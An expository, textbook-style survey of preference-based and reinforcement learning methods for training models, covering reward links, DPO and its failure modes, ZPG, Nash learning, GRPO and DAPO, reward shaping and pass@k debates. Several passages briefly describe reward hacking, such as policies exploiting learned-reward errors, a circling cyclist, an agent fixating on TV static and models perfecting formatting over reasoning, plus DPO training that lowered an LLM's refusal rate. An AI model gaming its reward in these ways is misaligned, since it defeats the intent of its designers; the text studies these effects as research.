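Christiano and colleagues trained their robots with 700 human comparisons per task, and taught one a backflip with about an hour of feedback. They discarded pairs of clips that the person judged incomparable, but the reward model's ranking is still complete because it gives every clip a number, including those in the discarded pairs.

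New comparisons kept arriving as the policy changed, which prevented it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Language-model training often uses a fixed set of comparisons instead, and adds a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective for each prompt as

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

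where y is an answer sampled from the policy π, and π_ref is the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's answers. In practice, the algorithm subtracts β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from the reward of each answer and runs PPO. With β = 0.1, an answer that has become 7.4 times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.2. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

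### What the fitted number means

Pairwise comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the reward. Adding a constant to the rewards of all the answers to a prompt leaves the differences between them unchanged, and Rafailov and colleagues show that it leaves the best policy unchanged too. If people only compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt has its own arbitrary zero, so a reward of 3 on one prompt can't be compared with a reward of 2 on another. Comparisons therefore can't express a limit such as "no more harm than this". *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses this by also collecting yes-or-no judgments of whether a single episode is harmless.

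A reward gap of 1 between two answers means that 73% of people prefer the higher-scored one, which may not be what a designer wants the unit to mean. If an engineer hires more careful annotators, the gaps grow even though the answers haven't changed, and the drift penalty then restrains the policy less.

The relative size of two reward gaps depends on the assumed link between gaps and votes. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B, and 90% prefer C to D.

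| Assumed link | Gap at 73% | Gap at 90% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | 0.99 | 2.20 | 2.2 |
| Logistic, but 10% of votes are random | 1.13 | 2.83 | 2.5 |
| Normal (probit) | 0.61 | 1.28 | 2.1 |
| Linear, 0.5 + x | 0.23 | 0.40 | 1.7 |

All four fit the votes perfectly. Christiano and colleagues used the one with random votes, because people make some mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. In *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, Zhang and Ying (2024) explain the choice of link as an assumption about how people's private tastes are distributed. The link is probit if tastes follow a normal distribution and logistic if they follow a Gumbel distribution.

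More comparisons can partly test the link. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the plain logistic link predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, the probit link 89% and the linear link 96%. A few hundred votes would rule out the linear link, but telling 88% from 89% takes thousands. The order of the answers is the same under all three links, so it is the most trustworthy part of the fit.

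### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to drop the reward model and the reinforcement learning, and to train the policy on the comparisons with a single classification loss. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), relies on a property of the best policy under the drift penalty. Suppose that

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

were higher for answer A than for answer B. Moving a little probability from B to A would then improve the objective. So at the optimum this quantity must be the same for every answer. If we call the common value β log Z, we get

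π(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z and r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Z is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which is far too long to compute. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z cancels. Putting the difference into the logistic loss gives the DPO loss:

−log σ(β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))).

This is the reward model's loss, with the reward of an answer replaced by β times the change in its log-probability since the start of training. Backpropagation can differentiate this loss directly, since a language model computes the log-probability of any given answer.

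Suppose a prompt has only two answers, A and B, equally likely at the start, and 73% of annotators prefer A. With β = 1, the loss is lowest when the policy also picks A 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the policy picks A more than 99.99% of the time.

The gradient of the loss is

−β σ(r̂_l − r̂_w) [∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)],

where r̂ is the implied reward. The terms in brackets are the same scores that REINFORCE multiplies by a reward. DPO multiplies them by a weight between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the model currently assigns to the wrong winner. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 once the implied gap is 2 in the right direction, and rises to 0.88 if it is 2 in the wrong direction. So no numerical reward enters from outside, but the loss still treats the policy as a set of real-valued rewards and assumes a logistic link.

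In tests on language models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO with a reward model, and matched or beat it at summarization and single-turn dialogue. DPO's derivation assumes that the policy controls the whole outcome. This is true of text, where the next state is just the text so far plus the chosen token. But a policy for treating patients can only make a treatment more likely, not change how likely a patient is to respond well to it, so the formula for the best policy no longer holds.

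### Where DPO fails

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two answers' log-probabilities, so the loss can fall while both answers become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that it happens even with one prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely.

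A toy model shows how training a network to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" the most likely answer. Suppose the network places words on a line, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2, and the probability of a word is proportional to e^(h × position). At h = 0, all three are equally likely. Raising h favours "No" over "Never", as the training is meant to do, but it favours "Yes" even more because "Yes" lies further in the same direction. At h = 1, "Yes" has a probability of 84%, "No" 11% and "Never" 4%.

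The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Their theory attributes displacement to pairs whose two answers the network represents similarly, and removing the pairs with the most similar answers prevented the fall. That worked better than adding a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of preferred answers. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds displacement on test prompts as well as training prompts. It also notes that pairs with similar answers are common in current datasets, where the answers to a prompt often come from several language models.

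Another failure doesn't depend on how training proceeds. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, note that DPO's derivation assumes the policy can give any probability to any answer, which a real network can't do. In their example, three answers have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy has one parameter θ, with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Nearly all the comparisons are between answers 1 and 3. Answer 1 is better than answer 3, so DPO raises θ, which makes answer 2, the best of the three, less likely. With β = 10, θ settles at about 0.1 and the average reward falls from 1, its value at θ = 0, to 0.97, and more data of the same kind wouldn't prevent this.

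Reinforcement learning with the correct rewards would lower θ instead. This comparison slightly favors the older method, because a separate reward model also has limited capacity and may not find the correct rewards. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds variables to the loss so that the implied rewards can fit comparisons the policy alone can't. AuxDPO consistently beat DPO at matching held-out human preferences.

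Many other variants change the function applied to the gap. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) uses f(x) = −log σ(x) for DPO and f(x) = (x − 1)² for an alternative called IPO. If a share p of people prefer A, the IPO loss is lowest at a gap of 2p − 1, so a 73% majority gives a gap of 0.46. A unanimous vote gives a gap of 1, whereas DPO would keep widening the gap. IPO doesn't prevent displacement, because its loss also depends only on the gap, and Razin and colleagues observed displacement with IPO too.

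Researchers were still extending DPO in 2026. *Suan* (2026), a paper about safety training, describes SafeDPO, a variant that adds safety labels to the pairs. *FestDPO* (2026) estimates the loss from samples so that DPO can be used with generators that produce an output in a few steps and whose probabilities are hard to compute.

### Perturbing the policy and asking again

Zhang and Ying wanted a method that works when outcomes depend on chance and doesn't need a reward model. Theirs is called zeroth-order policy gradient (ZPG), because it estimates a slope from differences in value alone. Each update has five steps:

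1. Pick a random direction v of length 1 in parameter space, and make a second policy with parameters θ + μv.
2. Run N pairs of episodes, with one episode in each pair from either policy.
3. Show each pair to M people and record the share p who prefer the episode from the second policy.
4. Convert each share into a reward gap with the inverse link, σ⁻¹(p), and average the N gaps. This estimates how much better the second policy is.
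5. Multiply the average by d/μ, where d is the number of parameters, and by v. The result is an estimate of the gradient, and θ takes a step along it.

The algorithm never uses backpropagation. It does need a number for each pair, and it gets that number from the assumed link.

The conversion in step 4 can reverse the direction of the update. Suppose the second policy's episode gets 62% of the votes in four pairs and 5% in a fifth. It wins 50.6% of all votes, but with a logistic link the gaps are 0.49 in each of the first four pairs and −2.94 in the fifth. They average −0.20, so ZPG moves away from the second policy. That policy is usually slightly better and occasionally much worse, and the votes alone can't settle whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

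If the perturbation μ is too small, the two policies behave almost identically, people split nearly evenly between them, and dividing by μ magnifies the sampling error in their votes.

Zhang and Ying prove that ZPG converges to a stationary policy, though not necessarily the best one. The proof assumes that the link is known and that the policy's value changes smoothly with its parameters. The number of votes needed to bring the squared length of the gradient below ε is at most of the order of

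d⁸H³/ε⁵,

up to a logarithm, where H is the length of an episode. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies this bound by 256. It is an upper limit and the method may need far fewer votes, but it offers little comfort to anyone with a billion parameters.

The experiment with ZPG used a 5 × 5 grid with rewards on some squares, where moves went the wrong way 40% of the time. The policy had 100 parameters. Each update used 1,000 pairs of episodes, with 1,000 simulated judges voting on each pair, for a total of a million votes.

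| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| ZPG | 1.94 |
| Reward model and PPO | 1.80 |
| Online DPO (new pairs from the current policy) | 1.71 |
| DPO | −4.13 |

ZPG's lead over PPO is small, given the margin of error of 0.09 on each figure. DPO did badly partly because its formula doesn't allow for chance, and partly because its penalty kept it close to a poor starting policy.

Zhang's Sign-SZPO does not require knowing the link, because it uses only the sign of the estimated difference. It takes a majority vote and moves towards or away from v accordingly. In the example above, with one episode per comparison, the majority would favour the occasionally disastrous policy. The theory avoids this by having judges compare batches of episodes by their average return, and the remaining error shrinks as the batches grow. But the judges must then do the averaging. A doctor who can say which of two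 groups of fifty patients did better on average must already have some idea of how much worse some outcomes are than others.

The paper tests the method on two simulated robots, using one comparison between two episodes for each update. The simulated judges follow either a logistic link function, which the other methods assume, or a linear one.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
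|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model and PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

With the wrong link, ZPG's score fell by 388 points on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO's fell by fewer than 50 on each. According to the paper, ZPG still finds the right direction under the wrong link but takes steps of the wrong length. These robots' movements involve little chance, so the experiment doesn't test the kind of gamble where the link also determines the direction. The policy trained with the reward model ended up worse than it started because it learned to exploit the model's errors.

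### Preferences that run in a circle

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that every method with a link function assumes that preferences are transitive. The three doctors' majority preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) violate this assumption. Several methods instead train a network to find the von Neumann winner, which here picks each treatment a third of the time.

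*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, a network that reads two answers together and outputs the probability that one beats the other. The preference model can represent cyclic preferences because it doesn't score answers individually. Training becomes a game between two policies, each trained to produce answers that beat the other's. At a Nash equilibrium, neither policy can raise its probability of winning by changing alone, and in this game an equilibrium policy is a von Neumann winner.

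A policy that plays against itself can keep cycling, as a policy trained on ranks could in the last section. Suppose each doctor's vote counts equally, so that each majority is two thirds, and the policy picks A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. Against this policy, C wins 56.7% of the time, A 50% and B 43.3%. A common update multiplies each option's probability by e^(its win probability) and rescales, which gives 59.9% for A, 18.7% for B and 21.4% for C. This is slightly further from the solution, equal shares, than before (as measured by KL divergence). Every later step moves the policy further away, so it spirals outward around the solution.

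*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proposes Nash-MD, an algorithm in which the policy plays against a blend of itself and the initial policy. Suppose the initial policy picks the treatments equally often and has a weight of 10% in the blend. Applying the same update to the blend gives 57.3%, 20.1% and 22.6%, which is closer to equal shares. The paper proves that the final policy converges to an equilibrium, so there is no need to average over all of training. The equilibrium is for a game that penalises moving away from the initial policy, so a lopsided initial policy will make the result lopsided too. A variant, Nash-EMA, instead uses a running average of the policy's past parameters. The paper tests deep-network versions of both on text summarisation.

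In 2024, Yue Wu and colleagues introduced self-play preference optimisation, which turns the multiplicative update into a regression. The language model writes several answers to a prompt, and a preference model estimates how often each beats the others. Training then minimises the squared error between the change in each answer's log-probability and a target proportional to its win rate minus one half, so an answer that wins more than half the time becomes more likely. Each answer has its own target, whereas DPO's loss constrains only the gap between two answers.

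Learning from comparisons is also closely connected to the methods that seemed to need scores. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a simple form of self-play policy gradient is equivalent to running IPO on fresh pairs from the current policy. The paper proves that this method converges, but its analysis also suggests that training may be unstable. To address this, the paper proposes Nash Prox, which solves a series of easier games, each with a penalty for moving far from the previous game's solution.

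## Sparse and binary rewards

The methods in the last section need assumptions to turn people's votes into numbers. If a task has only two outcomes, success and failure, an engineer can pick almost any numbers. Suppose success earns a, failure earns b, and a is larger than b. A policy that succeeds with probability p has an expected return of

J = ap + b(1 − p) = b + (a − b)p.

Expected reward J rises with the probability of success p for any two reward values that rank success above failure, so the best policy is always the one most likely to succeed. With a third, intermediate outcome, the best policy could also depend on where its reward falls between the other two.

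Language models often learn from binary rewards, because a program can check whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write its goal as the average of a reward that is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses 1 and −1. Both choices give the same best policy and the same standardised advantages in GRPO.

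Rewards of 0 and −1 for failure are interchangeable only if the reward arrives once, at the end, without discounting. With discounting, an agent can gain by postponing a failure that gives −1, but not one that gives 0.

The doctor's problem has three outcomes, so a binary reward has to merge two of them. If only a cure counts as success, the risky treatment succeeds 50% of the time and the safe treatment 0%. If anything except "worse" counts, the safe treatment succeeds 100% of the time and the risky treatment 50%. The designer still decides how good "unchanged" is by choosing what counts as success.

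### Groups with identical rewards

A binary reward makes the objective simple but can make its gradient hard to estimate. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, so if all of them fail or all of them succeed, every advantage is zero. With G independent answers, this happens with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Chance of success | No signal from 8 answers | No signal from 64 answers |
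|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 93.8% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 52.6% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | Under 0.1% |

The figures for success rates of 99.9%, 99% and 90% are the same as those for 0.1%, 1% and 10%, respectively, but at the high rates the policy has little left to learn. On hard prompts, training depends on the rare groups that happen to include a success.

### Twenty correct choices in a row

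Suppose a task requires an agent to make 20 correct choices in a row, each between two actions, and any mistake ends the episode. A random policy succeeds about once in a million attempts (1 in 2²⁰). *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) uses a chain of choices like this to illustrate why the number of episodes an agent needs can grow exponentially with the length of a task.

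Unlimited samples wouldn't fully solve the problem. If the policy has a separate parameter for each choice and picks correctly with probability q each time, the slope of J with respect to each parameter is q²⁰(1 − q), or about 0.0000005 at q = 0.5. From there, gradient ascent with the exact slope and a learning rate of 1 would still need more than 200,000 steps to succeed half the time.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that in a similar chain, the exact gradient and many of the higher-order derivatives can be exponentially small in the chain's length. An algorithm that stops when the gradient is small would therefore stop at its starting policy. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models. If the reward depends only on the final answer and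 the solution has enough steps, the gradient is exponentially small at the start of training.

These results describe a worst case in which success at one step teaches the agent nothing about the next. *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (2018) points out that if the correct action is the same everywhere, a neural network can generalise and suddenly solve the whole chain, so the paper shuffles the correct actions to prevent this. Real tasks usually lie between these two extremes, since a model that learns to multiply in one problem can use the skill in another.

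### Shaping the reward

A designer can add rewards for progress. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to do this without changing the best policy. The designer gives every state a potential Φ(s), which is a guess at how promising the state is, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an episode that starts in s₀ and ends in s_T, nearly all the terms cancel:

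Σₜ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential Φ of every final state is 0, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. No action can affect that sum, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

In the chain, let the potential after k correct choices be k/20, with no discounting. Each correct choice now earns 0.05, and a mistake after k correct choices earns −k/20. The total reward is still 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, but the agent gets feedback from the first choice onwards.

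Only some algorithms can use this feedback. An actor-critic method updates its policy after single steps, so it can learn from the first 0.05. GRPO compares answers by total reward, and eight failed answers still have equal totals after shaping, so potential-based shaping does nothing for plain GRPO. Even with algorithms that can use shaping, a misleading potential can send the agent in the wrong direction for a long time, although shaping doesn't change the best policy.

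Rewards for progress can change the best policy if they aren't derived from a potential function. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist received a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. With an undiscounted potential function, the progress rewards over a full circle add up to zero, because the penalty for riding away cancels the reward for riding back.

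### Exploration bonuses and relabelled goals

An exploration bonus rewards the agent for visiting unfamiliar states. A simple version is c/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited the state and c is a constant that sets the bonus's size. The bonus falls from c on the first visit to 0.1c on the hundredth, which encourages the agent to seek out states it has rarely visited. In the chain, the agent would learn the first choice because it earns the bonus for reaching the second state, and so on down the chain, without ever having received the final reward.

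Bonuses can also fix the flat gradient. *MADE* (2021) tests a bonus for moving away from explored regions on a chain where the algorithm knows the gradient exactly, so the results don't depend on sampling. Plain policy gradient gets stuck, but with the bonus it quickly reaches the best policy. This bonus also seems to work better than bonuses for keeping the policy random.

While a bonus lasts, the agent is maximising something other than success, so designers usually shrink the bonus over time. Bonuses for surprise are also easy to exploit. An agent rewarded for every observation it fails to predict may stay in front of a television showing static, because static is unpredictable.

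Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues took a different approach in 2017 with hindsight experience replay. The policy receives a goal as part of its input, such as the position a robot should push a block to. If the block ends up elsewhere, the algorithm stores the episode a second time, with the block's actual position as the goal and a reward for success. Every failure then becomes an example of how to reach some position, and the policy can generalise from those positions to the one the designer wants.

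Relabeling requires goals that resemble each other. A wrong answer to a mathematical problem may be the right answer to a different problem, but nobody knows which one, and learning to solve it might not help with the original. Relabeling can also overstate the chance of success when outcomes are random. If the algorithm relabels each episode of a risky treatment with the outcome it produced, every episode with the goal "cured" succeeds, even though the treatment cures only half of patients.

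### Easier tasks and partial credit

A curriculum begins with tasks the agent can sometimes solve. In the chain, a designer could start the agent one choice from the end, where it succeeds half the time, and move the starting point back one choice whenever the agent succeeds reliably. The agent then learns the 20 choices one at a time, instead of having to guess them all correctly in one attempt, which happens about once in a million tries. This works only if the designer can start the agent in the middle of a task.

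For language models, easier problems can play the same role. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) studies a task that the starting model never solves in repeated attempts. The baseline methods it tests stay at zero success, but mixing in easier samples works, even with a reward only for correct final answers.

Another option is to reward individual steps of a solution. Someone then has to judge the steps or train a model to do it, and the policy can learn to exploit that model's mistakes. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *COPO* that even a partial reward for correct formatting may lead a model to perfect its formatting and neglect its reasoning. Suppose a badly formatted answer scores 0, a well-formatted wrong answer 0.1 and a correct answer 1. If four of eight answers are well formatted and none is correct, GRPO gives those four an advantage of 1 and the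 others −1, the same as if the four had been correct. Once all eight are well formatted but still wrong, their advantages are all 0 and provide no learning signal.

Programming tasks offer a natural form of partial credit, the share of tests that a program passes. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) uses this share as the reward on problems for which no sampled program passes every test. Training stalls after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct, but it works as a warm-up. When training continues from that model with a pass-or-fail reward, the success rate stays below 1% for about 450 steps and then jumps as the model discovers the key strategy. Training on partial credit probably stalls because a program can pass many tests without the right idea, so small improvements needn't lead to a solution.

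For numerical answers, the designer can reward being close. Jiao, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Operator*, train models that answer questions about distances and sizes in videos, with the reward

r = 2 / (1 + e^(k·error²)).

A perfect answer earns 1. With distances in metres, an error of 10 centimetres earns 0.995 when k is 1 and 0.54 when k is 100. The schedule raises k from 1 to 100 during training, so the reward starts lenient and ends close to pass or fail. The method also multiplies each GRPO advantage by r.

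| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, right or wrong | 54.4% |
| GRPO, smooth reward with fixed k | 53.8% |
| Advantage multiplied by r, fixed k | 55.4% |
| Advantage multiplied by r, rising k | 60.0% |

The smooth reward alone didn't help. Jiao and colleagues say that multiplying the advantage by the reward r recovers the signal from poor answers, but r is never above 1, so it can only shrink an advantage. The multiplier more likely helps because plain GRPO exaggerates small differences. In a group of two, rewards of 0.02 and 0.01 give advantages of 1 and −1, just as 0.9 and 0.1 do. The multiplier reduces these advantages to 0.02 and −0.01 for the first pair and to 0.9 and −0.1 for the second, so the model learns mainly from good answers.

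### Filtering groups

DAPO discards groups of answers that all receive the same reward. Its dynamic sampling keeps drawing prompts until the batch contains only groups with both correct and wrong answers. The experiments trained Qwen2.5-32B with 16 answers per prompt. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, the model scored 30% with plain GRPO. Four other changes raised the score to 42%, and adding dynamic sampling last raised it to 50%.

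A discarded group would have contributed a gradient of zero anyway, so the filter doesn't change the average direction of an update. It makes the update larger and less noisy, because every group in the batch now contributes. It also requires more sampling. At a success rate of 1%, the algorithm has to generate almost seven groups of 16 answers, on average, to keep one. *DAPO* argues that training isn't necessarily slower, since generating a few very long answers usually takes most of the time.

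Other results are less favourable. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked at around step 75, after which training went better without dynamic sampling. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) argues that the filter increases the average penalty for wrong answers far more than the average reward for correct ones. With eight answers per group and a success rate of 1%, the average penalty grows about 15-fold, but only because the filter removes wrong answers whose advantage was zero. In a group that the filter keeps, one correct answer among eight still gets an advantage of 2.65, and each of the seven wrong ones still gets −0.38.

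A more serious objection is that the filter leaves the hardest prompts unlearned. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) samples more answers for these prompts instead of dropping them. For a prompt with a 1% success rate, going from 8 to 64 answers raises the chance of getting both correct and incorrect answers from 8% to 47%.

### Reusing failed groups

Han and colleagues think that a group of answers with identical rewards still contains information. Their method, COPO, compares each prompt's average reward with those of the other prompts in the batch and applies the result to all of that prompt's answers. If every answer to a prompt fails while other prompts have higher average rewards, all the failed answers become less likely. The more varied a prompt's answers are, the more weight COPO gives to the usual comparison within the group.

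They trained two Qwen2.5 models for about 60 steps, with six answers per prompt.

| Model and test | GRPO | DAPO | COPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, MATH-500 | 55.8% | 55.9% | 60.4% |
| 3 billion parameters, AIME 2024 | 7.1% | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| 7 billion parameters, MATH-500 | 63.6% | 62.2% | 65.8% |
| 7 billion parameters, AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 11.8% | 13.9% |

In a separate run with the smaller model, using the comparison across prompts only for groups that failed completely raised the MATH-500 score from 55.8% to 58.9%, so these groups seem useful. The size of COPO's lead is less certain, because the table gives its best results, and other settings for mixing the two comparisons scored as low as 55.2% on the same test.

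Making wrong answers less likely doesn't produce a right one, though. When every answer to a prompt so far has failed, *XRPO* (Bamba, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adds similar problems to the prompt, with solutions the model found earlier in training. In a preliminary test, these examples let Qwen3-1.7B solve 15–20% of the prompts on which it had failed every time. XRPO also changes how many answers each prompt gets. Every prompt starts with four, and further answers go mainly to prompts whose average reward is still uncertain, with a bonus for prompts that have had few attempts. Correct answers that the model was unlikely to generate receive a larger advantage.

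Without solved examples in the prompt, XRPO averaged 35.1% accuracy on three mathematics competitions from 2025, compared with 30.9% for DAPO and 33.2% for GSPO, a newer variant of GRPO. With a majority vote over 32 answers, XRPO scored 45.6% and GSPO 41.1%. Each competition has 30 problems, so XRPO's majority-vote lead over GSPO is only four problems out of 90.

### New abilities or better reliability

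Yue and colleagues argue that this kind of training mostly makes models more reliable at what they could already do. They measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. RLVR models solved more problems than their base models (the same models before this training) when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256.

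The base models' correct answers did not appear to be just lucky guesses. Among the hardest problems that the base model solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, 24 of 25 had at least one correct chain of reasoning. The base model already assigned high probability to the solutions that RLVR models produced. Six training algorithms gave similar results, and sampling 32 answers per prompt instead of 8 helped only slightly. Training on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k.

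Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 61%. The second problem rarely produces a useful group, so if updates for other problems lower its success rate, few updates raise it again. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds this kind of loss on problems that the base model solves only occasionally, and proposes keeping the model close to its original behaviour on them.

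A model can therefore gain new abilities even as its pass@256 falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that the base model failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some become solvable during training, but a growing number of other problems stop being solved. Some of these changes would happen by chance without any training. A model that solves a problem 0.3% of the time has a 46% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and may well succeed in the next 256. In the paper's other experiment, which is more convincing, restricting updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

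The length of training also matters. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), the pass rate at the largest k fell sharply until about step 160 and then rose slowly along with pass@1. An experiment that stopped at step 160 would have supported Yue and colleagues' conclusion.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report the largest gains at high k. They sample 256 answers per problem to find problems a model can barely solve and problems it just misses. The model is then trained on a teacher's solutions to 10 of each, and GRPO continues on problems of suitable difficulty. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 points higher than for the base models, while with ordinary RLVR it was 0.5 points lower. Because the method includes a teacher,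 this doesn't show that reinforcement learning can add abilities by itself, but it does suggest that a small number of solutions can be enough for it to start doing so.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which answers a model gives but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) likewise finds that internal representations barely change, which favours easy problems. It also finds that learning hard problems can still expand what a model can solve, though the model forgets easier ones. On unfamiliar types of task, where the model forgets little, pass@k can rise.

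Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so in principle training never adds an answer that wasn't there. But few people would say that the random policy in the chain can do the task because it finds the solution once in a million attempts. Yue and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting k to realistic numbers, such as 128 or 1,024. By that standard, *RL Grokking Recipe* is good evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities, since its model went from no successes to a working strategy without a teacher's solutions, although it needed partial credit to do so.

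## Vector-valued rewards

A designer who rewards a model for both correct answers and correct formatting usually adds the two rewards together before training starts. Keeping them separate gives a vector-valued reward, r = (r₁, …, r_k), with one real number for each objective. Each component has its own return Gᵢ and expected return Jᵢ, so the agent can still add and average rewards, but it no longer has a single J to maximize.

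### Several gradients and one step

The score-function estimator works for each component separately:

∇Jᵢ = E[Gᵢ ∇log π].

A reward with k components produces k gradients, which can point in different directions. Each update can move the parameters in only one direction, so the algorithm needs a rule for combining the gradients.

Suppose a doctor wants a treatment that relieves both pain and nausea, and the policy has two parameters. The gradient is (3, −1) for pain relief and (−1, 1) for nausea relief. A small step changes each objective at a rate equal to the dot product of the step and that objective's gradient. The two gradients have a dot product of −4, so a step along either one worsens the other objective. A step along their sum, (2, 0), raises pain relief at a rate of 6 and lowers nausea relief at a rate of 2. Whether this step is an improvement depends on how much the patient minds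 each symptom.

### The Pareto front

One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) explains that dominance only partly orders the policies, so finding the best one takes extra information about what the user wants. (In the terms of the earlier axioms, dominance isn't complete.) A scalarisation function, or utility function, supplies this information by turning the vector into one number.

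Suppose drug A relieves all of a patient's pain and none of the nausea, drug B does the reverse, and drug C relieves 40% of each. The last row of the table shows a policy that gives each patient A or B by coin toss.

| Treatment | Average relief (pain, nausea) | Lower of the two averages | Average of each patient's lower result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
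| A or B by coin toss | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |

None of the three drugs dominates another, yet no linear weighting selects C. If pain has weight w and nausea 1 − w, then A scores w, B scores 1 − w and C scores 0.4, and either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a general limitation of linear weights, which never favour a policy in a concave part of the Pareto front.

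The coin toss beats C on both averages, so C is no longer on the front if the hospital may randomise. Hayes and colleagues note that if policies can be random, mixtures of the policies that are best under some linear weights are enough to maximise any increasing function of the averages. But the coin toss leaves every patient with no relief from one of the two symptoms, so a patient who cares about both would prefer C.

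The third column applies a function u to the average outcome, u(E[G]), and the fourth applies u to each outcome and then averages, E[u(G)]. The two agree when u is linear. Otherwise, the choice between them depends on who receives the outcomes. A commuter with a flexible employer can make up for a late day with an early one, so the average matters. A commuter who pays a fine for each late arrival needs every journey to be on time. Hayes and colleagues, who give this example, compare medical treatment to the second case and add that patients would probably object to being given medicines at random.

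### Scoring the average outcome

Suppose the goal is to maximise f(J₁, …, J_k), where f is differentiable. By the chain rule,

∇f = Σᵢ (∂f/∂Jᵢ) ∇Jᵢ = E[(Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ) ∇log π], with wᵢ = ∂f/∂Jᵢ.

This is the ordinary policy gradient for a weighted sum of the rewards, except that the weights depend on the current averages, so they change as the policy learns.

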